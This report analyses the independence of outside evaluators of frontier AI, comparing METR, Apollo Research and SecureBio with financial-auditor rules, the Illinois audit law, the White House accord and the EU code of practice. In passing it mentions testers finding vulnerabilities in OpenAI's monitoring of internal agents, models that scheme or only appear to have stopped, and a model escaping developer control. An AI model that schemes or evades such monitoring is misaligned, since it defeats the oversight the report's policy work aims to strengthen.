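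The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun to give a METR team such access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI also let METR and Redwood employees spend three weeks testing its monitoring of internal agents. METR published the results on 22 October and reported that the testers had found new vulnerabilities.

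Charnock, Williams and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree on terms in advance. Evaluators would get any information they asked for unless the developer gave them a specific reason for refusing. They would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control, while the developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. Evaluators would state whether the redactions mattered to their conclusions.

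Anthropic's November terms met the last condition, but they let Anthropic redact any non-public information, which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. A narrower clause might list what the company may remove, such as training methods or security details, and prohibit it from removing a finding because it is embarrassing.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

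The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Parts of both accounts could be true. An employee whose job includes talking to METR could still break a rule about what to share or how. A company could also enforce such a rule more strictly when it dislikes what the evaluator learns. The public statements don't establish what happened here.

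Whatever OpenAI's reasons, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Someone who might have mentioned a worrying test result informally could wait for a lawyer's permission or say nothing. METR would lose that information even if its agreement with OpenAI stayed the same, and might never know. Clear written rules about what staff may tell evaluators, with protection for those who follow them, would reduce this risk. METR's report on OpenAI's monitoring appeared 13 days after the announcement, so the dispute did not stop OpenAI and METR from completing that project.

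### Why developers want control

Developers have good reasons for some of these restrictions. Anthropic says some of its safety information could help malicious users, and other information, such as how it trains models or how much computing power it uses, is commercially sensitive. Even the probabilities a model assigns to words can help an outsider work out its size and design. An evaluator who works with several developers may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

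Attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it called the incidents near-misses and spent more on security. METR also considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for trade secrets.

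Developers can protect secrets without denying evaluators access. In their paper on access levels, Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, records of what evaluators open, and secure rooms for reading documents. All of these take up the developer's staff time, which is scarce just before a release. Developers also don't need power over an evaluator's conclusions to protect secrets. METR was able to state its main conclusions about Anthropic in November even though the company had removed much of the evidence behind them.

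Critics worry about these restrictions partly because the relationship is unequal. METR needs a developer's permission to test a model before release, but the developer can release the model without METR's report. Two of the ten experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed pointed out that developers give this access voluntarily. METR's donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but donations can't solve this problem. They make it easier for an evaluator to refuse bad terms, but an evaluator that refuses may have no model to test.

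METR once wrote that it had not intended "to claim to have audited anything" or to provide meaningful oversight. It presents much of its work with developers as a trial of how outside evaluation could work. Developers may accept a trial more readily than an inspection with formal consequences, and evaluators can learn which kinds of access are useful. But a developer can cite the trial in its system card while keeping the right to end it.

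Evaluators don't always lose access after criticizing a developer. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access in October, five months after METR published its critical review. Developers also gain credibility from working with a respected evaluator, and several have now publicly promised to use an independent one. But they can switch evaluators without breaking that promise, and groups they never invited, or stopped inviting, can't raise their complaints in a system card.

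## Would frontier evaluators meet the independence rules for financial auditors?

No evaluator of frontier models would meet all the independence rules for financial auditors. METR takes no fees from developers, so it would pass the rules on fees more easily than any accounting firm, but the free tokens it receives and its help with developers' safety policies would be problems under the rules. Every evaluator would also fail the requirements that an independent committee appoint the auditor and that a public body inspect the auditor's work, neither of which an evaluator can satisfy alone.

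### What financial auditors have to do

Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, and independence rules try to limit how far this affects the audit. For companies listed on American stock exchanges, most of these rules come from the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 2-01 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Accountants in many other countries follow the ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA).

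The SEC's general test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think the auditor capable of objective and impartial judgement. New York City's definition of an independent bias auditor uses much the same words but leaves out the investor. More specific rules support the test:

- Financial interests: the firm, the people working on the audit, their supervisors, and those people's spouses and dependants may not own a single share in the client.
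- Contingent fees: the fee may not depend on the result.
- Other services: the auditor may not keep the client's books, design its financial information systems, run its internal audit or make management decisions. Permitted services, such as most tax advice, need approval in advance from the client's audit committee.
- Appointment: that committee, made up of directors independent of management, hires, pays and oversees the auditor.
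- Rotation: the partner in charge and the partner who reviews the audit must hand over after five years and stay away for another five. The company can keep the same firm.
- Cooling-off: a firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. Someone who moves from the client to the firm can't work on the audit of any period in which they were the client's employee.
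- Fee dependence: IESBA's code requires safeguards when a listed company supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running. The American rules set no fixed percentage.
- Inspection: the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It publishes part of each report.

These rules manage the conflict of interest without removing it. The audit committee, rather than the managers whose figures the auditor checks, chooses the auditor, but the committee's members are still directors of the client, and the client still pays the auditor.

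### How three evaluators compare

The table applies these rules to METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio. SecureBio tests models for biological risks and asks some companies to cover its costs. "Undisclosed" means that the group's short public statement of its practices does not settle the point. METR and SecureBio also have longer conflict-of-interest policies.

| Rule for financial auditors | METR | Apollo Research | SecureBio |
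|---|---|---|---|
| No shares in the client | Undisclosed; it promises to reduce conflicts and disclose any that remain | Met for individual staff, who sit out if they have a financial interest | Met for individual staff, through an industry standard it has adopted |
| No contingent fees | Met; it takes no fees | Met; its policy forbids them | Met; its policy forbids them |
| No conflicting services | Not met on a strict reading; it helps developers with their safety policies | Undisclosed; it refuses separate grants and investments, but its norms don't mention advice | Undisclosed |
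| Appointment by independent directors | Not met; the developer decides whom to let in | Not met, for the same reason | Not met, for the same reason |
| Rotation of senior staff | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Cooling-off periods | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| No more than 15% of fees from one client | Not applicable; it takes no fees | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; its reports say whether the developer provided funding |
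| Public inspection | Not met; no public inspector exists | Not met, for the same reason | Not met, for the same reason |

Much less is public about Irregular. OpenAI's ban on contingent fees covers Irregular's work for it, but outsiders can't calculate how much Irregular depends on OpenAI. Because Irregular is backed by venture capital, it also matters whether any of its investors own part of a developer, a question that doesn't arise for the other three.

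The evaluators could disclose several of the missing facts themselves. For example, Apollo could publish the share of its income that comes from its largest client. Individuals can also limit their own conflicts of interest. Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before founding METR, reports having sold all personal OpenAI equity to limit conflicts with METR's work.

### Three hard cases

METR's free tokens would probably break IESBA's rule on gifts, which forbids auditors to accept anything from an audit client unless its value is trivial. METR calls the tokens "significant". The tokens it uses to test the developer's own model are more like access than a gift, much as an accountant may use a client's office and computers during an audit. That comparison doesn't cover the tokens METR uses for its own research and engineering. Auditors may buy a client's products on ordinary terms, so METR could comply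 by paying the list price for those tokens. It could also keep accepting free tokens and publish the value it receives from each developer.

Joint research is harder to classify. The SEC asks whether a relationship gives the auditor and client a shared interest, puts the auditor in the position of checking its own work, or makes it an advocate for the client. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI jointly published research on training models not to scheme. If Apollo later evaluates a model trained with the same method, a good result will also make its own research look good. Yet the people who helped develop the method know best how a model might only appear to have stopped scheming. An accounting firm would normally have to at least assign different people, but a small evaluator may have nobody else with that expertise.

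The third case is helping a developer with its safety methods. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) reports that METR had continued to help AI companies develop their frontier safety policies, which explain how developers will respond to dangerous capabilities. METR also publishes reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. If METR had advised a developer on a danger threshold that later proved too high, it would have to criticise its own advice to point out the problem.

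Financial auditors can't design the systems that produce a client's accounts, but they routinely point out weaknesses in those systems and suggest improvements. METR's recommendations on OpenAI's methods for testing its gpt-oss models look more like the permitted kind of advice. Drafting a threshold for a developer would be closer to the forbidden kind, even if METR did it for free, because the self-review threat doesn't depend on a fee. Advising developers hasn't stopped METR from criticizing them publicly, as it did with Anthropic's reasoning.

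### A worked example of fee dependence

Suppose an evaluator has a yearly budget of $10 million, all from fees, and one developer pays it $2 million:

$2 million ÷ $10 million = 20%

This is above IESBA's 15% threshold for listed companies and other clients of public interest. If the evaluator were such a client's financial auditor, the code would let it stay at first. After the second year in a row above 15%, it would have to discuss the problem with the client's board and have an outside accountant review its work before it issued that year's opinion. The dependence would also have to be disclosed publicly. After five years in a row, the firm would have to give up the client unless it had a compelling public-interest reason to stay.

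The evaluator could get back to 15% by finding about $3.3 million of work from other clients, since $2 million is 15% of $13.3 million. It could also cut the contract to about $1.4 million. Cutting it to $1.5 million wouldn't be enough, because the evaluator's total income would also fall.

The code counts only fees. If donors gave $6 million of the same budget, the developer would supply half of the remaining $4 million in fees. The evaluator would be far above the threshold, even though losing the developer would still cost it only a fifth of its budget. The threshold is therefore a poor fit for evaluators with mixed funding. It also doesn't cover dependence on a donor, such as Epoch AI's reliance on Coefficient Giving for about 96% of its listed donations.

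An evaluator that worked only for frontier developers would struggle to meet the limit on fees from one client. Six companies signed the White House commitments. If an evaluator earned equal fees from all six and had no other clients, each would supply 16.7% of its income, which is over the limit. It would need at least seven clients of equal size to pass. A looser threshold of 30% would usually apply to developers whose shares aren't publicly traded, but an evaluator with three equal clients would exceed that too.

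### The rules that evaluators have proposed

Evaluators have begun to write their own independence rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published a standard and checklist called AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* says that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, founded and chairs the Forum. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has adopted it.

SecureBio's account of AEF-1 covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods, and the protection of sensitive information. Under its version, no funding depends on the results, and developers can point out confidential business information but can't redact a finding because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*,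 AEF-1 bars evaluators from taking part in an assessment if they or an immediate family member directly own equity in the company. This is close to the SEC's rule on owning shares.

Other parts of AEF-1 are also weaker than the auditors' rules. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they are testing, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Evaluators' donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

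Bak-Coleman illustrates these gaps with a story about two dolls, a brother and sister, who start an AI company and ask their father to invest. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity.

The auditors' rules would cover much of this. The SEC bars people from auditing a company that their sibling runs, and the brother couldn't audit any period in which he had worked there. Under IESBA's code, he would have to tell his firm about the job negotiations so that it could deal with the threat to his independence. But the auditors' rules barely cover the father's donation, because they were written for firms funded by fees. They also wouldn't stop the brother from worrying that he would lose access to the next model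 if he wrote a harsh report. Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 can't address that problem either.

After AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside developers' offices. Its conditions would bar developers from owning or governing these evaluators and from having "other significant commercial business" with them. The Forum also asks developers to bring in several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree. Listed companies normally have just one auditor and investors rarely see a second opinion, a problem that the rules for financial auditors mostly don't address. Using several evaluators would help with this.

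*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a system closer to the accountants'. Evaluators would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving in either direction between developers and auditors would face cooling-off periods. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

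The paper's four assurance levels describe how much an audit can establish, not who pays for it. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon, which involves more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's own statements, and a review of the whole company as well as its models. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. An evaluator could therefore meet every independence rule and still reach only the first level if the developer gave it little to examine. An evaluator that depended on one client might reach the second level's depth if it had excellent access, but readers would have more reason to doubt its judgement.

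Evaluators wrote much of this rulebook for themselves. The contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI, though the paper says contributors don't necessarily endorse every claim. Evaluators know the work, but they also have an interest in rules they can meet. Regulators have started to take part. In June 2026, the EU AI Office's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on independence and qualification requirements for outside evaluators of the riskiest general-purpose models.

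### Where the comparison breaks down

A listed company must publish audited accounts, so if it dismisses its auditor it has to hire another. An AI developer can usually go without an outside evaluation, at least until laws such as the one Illinois passed in 2026 take effect. An auditor's opinion also has a fixed legal role and is based on agreed accounting standards, and frontier evaluators issue no such opinion. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that evaluators' findings should count as "evidence, not verdicts", with regulators, courts and buyers deciding how to act on them.

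Readers can weigh an evaluator's report against other evidence, which is an argument for somewhat looser rules for evaluators than for financial auditors. But the argument holds only if other evidence exists, and there may be none when METR reports on a developer's confidential documents.

The shortage of experts is a stronger objection to copying the accountants' rules. According to the same paper, the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators they hire, and shared social circles could produce a "monoculture" of ideas about risk. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives examples from the Forum and its twelve member organisations. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, was once its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs another evaluation group, Guidelight,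 used to be a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI.

None of this shows that anyone softened a report, but a strict rule might leave few people to do evaluations. A rule that barred anyone who had ever worked for a developer from evaluating any developer would exclude METR's founder. The accountants' rules are less strict. They would bar a former OpenAI researcher from evaluating models built while the researcher worked there, but would not permanently bar the researcher from evaluating OpenAI's other models.

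Rotation is also difficult for small groups, although Charnock and colleagues note that it can reduce familiarity and the risk that a developer captures evaluators over repeated assessments. A large accounting firm can replace one partner with another who knows the industry, but an evaluator with two specialists in biological weapons can't easily send one away for five years. Brundage and colleagues suggest that groups without enough expertise subcontract work or form consortia, which would also make it easier to replace one person.

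Evaluators and developers could adopt some of the rules with very little loss of expertise. Evaluators could sell their stock in developers, publish how much of their income comes from each one, and wait a year before taking a job at a company they have just assessed. Developers could let their independent directors choose the evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* goes further, proposing that a separate fund administrator choose evaluators and pay them with money collected from the companies. It also proposes mixing simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work without telling them which ones are tests, an idea borrowed from forensic laboratories. An inspector could then check whether evaluators, including those who used to work for the developer, report a fault that is known to be there.

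## What do audit mandates for frontier developers leave to the developer?

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to have an independent audit every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this as the first such requirement in the United States. The developer will still choose and pay the auditor and write the safety framework that the auditor checks it against. The White House accord of September 2026 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also call for outside checks, but signing either is voluntary.

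### Who needs an audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit requirement begins a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the law is formally called, applies it to any company that:

- has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning
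- had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

A start-up with a very capable model and $400 million in revenue does not have to be audited. If its revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it becomes a "large frontier developer" on 1 January 2029, and the audit requirement applies 90 days later.

### What the auditor checks

Each large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity, but the developer only has to describe its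 approach to each, and it sets the thresholds itself.

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to delay a release if the model helps more than 20% of novices complete a step in making a dangerous virus. The developer runs the test, gets 15% and releases the model. The auditor can check that the test took place and that the developer respected its own limit. The Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 20% is too high, and the recommendations it calls for are only about how the developer can better ensure compliance. European platform audits are restricted in a similar way.

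The developer can also change the framework without anyone's approval, but must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. Because breaking the framework can lead to a fine, the developer has a reason to promise less. An auditor can more easily show that a company broke a promise to test every model monthly than a promise to test "regularly". The blog anintent similarly argues that a framework becomes a compliance document with different incentives once an outside auditor has to sign off on it.

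The audit covers all of section 10 of the Act, which also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer has publicly called a model's risk very low, the auditor may therefore have to consider whether the evidence supports that claim. The prohibition does not cover reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest misjudgement would not necessarily violate it.

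The rules on reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor needs to examine those subjects only as far as the developer's framework covers them.

### Who can do the audit, and who pays

The developer hires the auditor, and no state body has to approve the choice. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by using specialist subcontractors.

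The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". No agreed auditing standards exist for frontier models, so two competent auditors could examine the same developer very differently and both claim to comply.

The Illinois Act forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. It still allows the developer to "compensate a third party for its services", but bans contingent fees. By contrast, New York City's rule on bias audits leaves unstated whether the client may pay its auditor.

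The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares surely count, and the Act makes no exception for small holdings, so Epoch AI, which invests partly in AI stocks, might have to sell any Alphabet shares before it could audit Google. But the ban applies to the audit firm, not its staff. If an individual auditor owns shares in the developer, the report must disclose the conflict, but the Act doesn't expressly remove that person from the audit. The Act also doesn't mention stakes held by an auditor's donors.

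The Act also doesn't expressly stop a consultancy from writing a developer's framework in 2027 and auditing the developer in 2028. A court might decide that such an audit was not "independent", a word the Act uses but doesn't define. The Act doesn't limit fee dependence or require cooling-off periods or rotation, while financial auditors are subject to all three kinds of rule. Proposals to have an outside body appoint the auditor, or a common fund pay it, would take those decisions away from the developer.

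### What the auditor sees

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, a legal right METR doesn't have when it evaluates a model. But the Act doesn't establish who decides what is necessary, and it doesn't expressly mention access to the model. An auditor who wanted to repeat one of the developer's tests would have to argue that the model counted as necessary material.

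To protect trade secrets and security, the developer can make auditors read documents on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions are sensible, but an auditor without copies or full notes will find it harder to defend a disputed finding.

### What the report contains, and who reads it

The report must cover:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10
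- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority
- the names of the people who worked on the audit
- any conflicts of interest those people have, and how the auditor manages conflicts
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed.

The lead auditor has to sign the audit report. The report has to disclose more about conflicts and access than most reports on frontier models have. But it doesn't have to state the auditor's fee or list what else the auditor sells to the developer.

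The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings. It makes the redactions itself, but may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Anthropic's right to redact METR's November 2026 report was much broader.

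State officials may not see much more than the public. The developer sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, and if they request the report, the same redactions apply. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. But the audit clause gives officials no right to demand one. Under the Digital Services Act, regulators receive complete audit reports. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, so the Attorney General might be able to obtain it in a lawsuit.

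The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver the report and no minimum period for the audit to cover. The framework and audit requirements both start on 1 January 2028, so the first audits could cover only a few months of compliance. The Act also doesn't address draft reports, so a developer could dispute findings for weeks before it formally receives the report and the 30 days begin.

### Penalties

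A developer that has no audit, fails to publish the required documents, or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. If a thorough audit cost $2 million, skipping the first audit could be cheaper than buying it, although the developer would also have to explain the omission to customers and investors.

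An unfavourable report carries no penalty of its own, but it could show the Attorney General that the developer broke its framework. This gives the developer a reason to prefer a lenient auditor. The Act does not penalise auditors for poor work.

### Arguments over the Illinois law

Pritzker said the law makes Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, quoted by anintent, argued for outside checks, complaining that "AI companies grade their own homework". Under the Illinois law, developers will still write much of the standard they are judged against, but an outside party will have to judge whether they meet it.

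Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this independent verification with earlier laws, which rely mainly on what developers disclose. California's SB 53 has no audit requirement, and New York legislators removed one from the RAISE Act during negotiations. SB 53 does require developers to report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing their models, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

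The main practical objection to compulsory audits is that there are too few independent experts, since every large developer will need an auditor from the same date. Some developers may end up with auditors who can inspect records but don't know how to question a safety test. President Trump objects to regulation more generally. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports his view that AI companies should police themselves.

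### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX have promised to hire auditors a year before Illinois requires it. Under the two-page accord of 29 September 2026, as Mascellino describes it, each company should have:

1. internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour
2. an internal team that checks those controls
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
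4. a committee of independent directors that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The committee is useful because it lets the auditor report to someone other than the managers responsible for the controls. A listed company's audit committee appoints the auditor and approves its fee, but the companies have not announced that this committee will do either.

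On 3 December, the companies agreed that each would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This wording differs from the accord's, since an auditor can check a company's controls without testing its models. The companies also promised to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" for the board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

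As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The committee could therefore review compliance before any auditor has reported, and the company would still have met every deadline.

| | Illinois law | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The company; no selection rules announced |
| Payment | The developer pays; no contingent fees | No rule announced |
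| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Required but not defined |
| Who sees the report | The public and state officials, with redactions | The board committee; no promise to publish |
| Penalty for having no audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None |

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the accord as "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Google's Sundar Pichai called the moment "historic and consequential". A voluntary agreement can also begin within months, and companies may learn which kinds of audit are useful before legislators set the rules.

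Desai of Schellman warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start work, and reports to make clear what the assessor left out.

Choosing an auditor is politically sensitive too. Shortly before the accord, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* attacks on some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much research on AI risk. A company that wants to please the administration might avoid those evaluators for reasons unrelated to competence.

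Illinois will let developers comply with a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own Act, but only if it requires substantially equivalent audits. The accord would probably not qualify, because it imposes no legal requirements.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, those the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". For each such risk, the developer is expected to test the model internally and have qualified independent outsiders evaluate it. The outsiders evaluate the model rather than audit the company's compliance.

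There are two exceptions. The first applies when a model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. Among other conditions, the new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks. A developer could not use this exception for the biological risk of a flagship model that beats its predecessor at biology, but might use it for a minor update. The developer makes the comparison, so its own tests help determine whether outsiders need to test the model.

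The second exception applies when the developer has searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. The exception is reasonable when evaluators are scarce, but a search may also fail because the developer offers too little time or insists on controlling publication.

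The developer has to justify either exception in its report to the EU AI Office, which can challenge the reasoning. If the developer uses an outside evaluator, it explains that choice in the same report. The public doesn't automatically receive the report.

Anthropic supported the code, saying it advanced transparency, safety and accountability. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Both companies were judging the code as a whole rather than its rules on evaluators.
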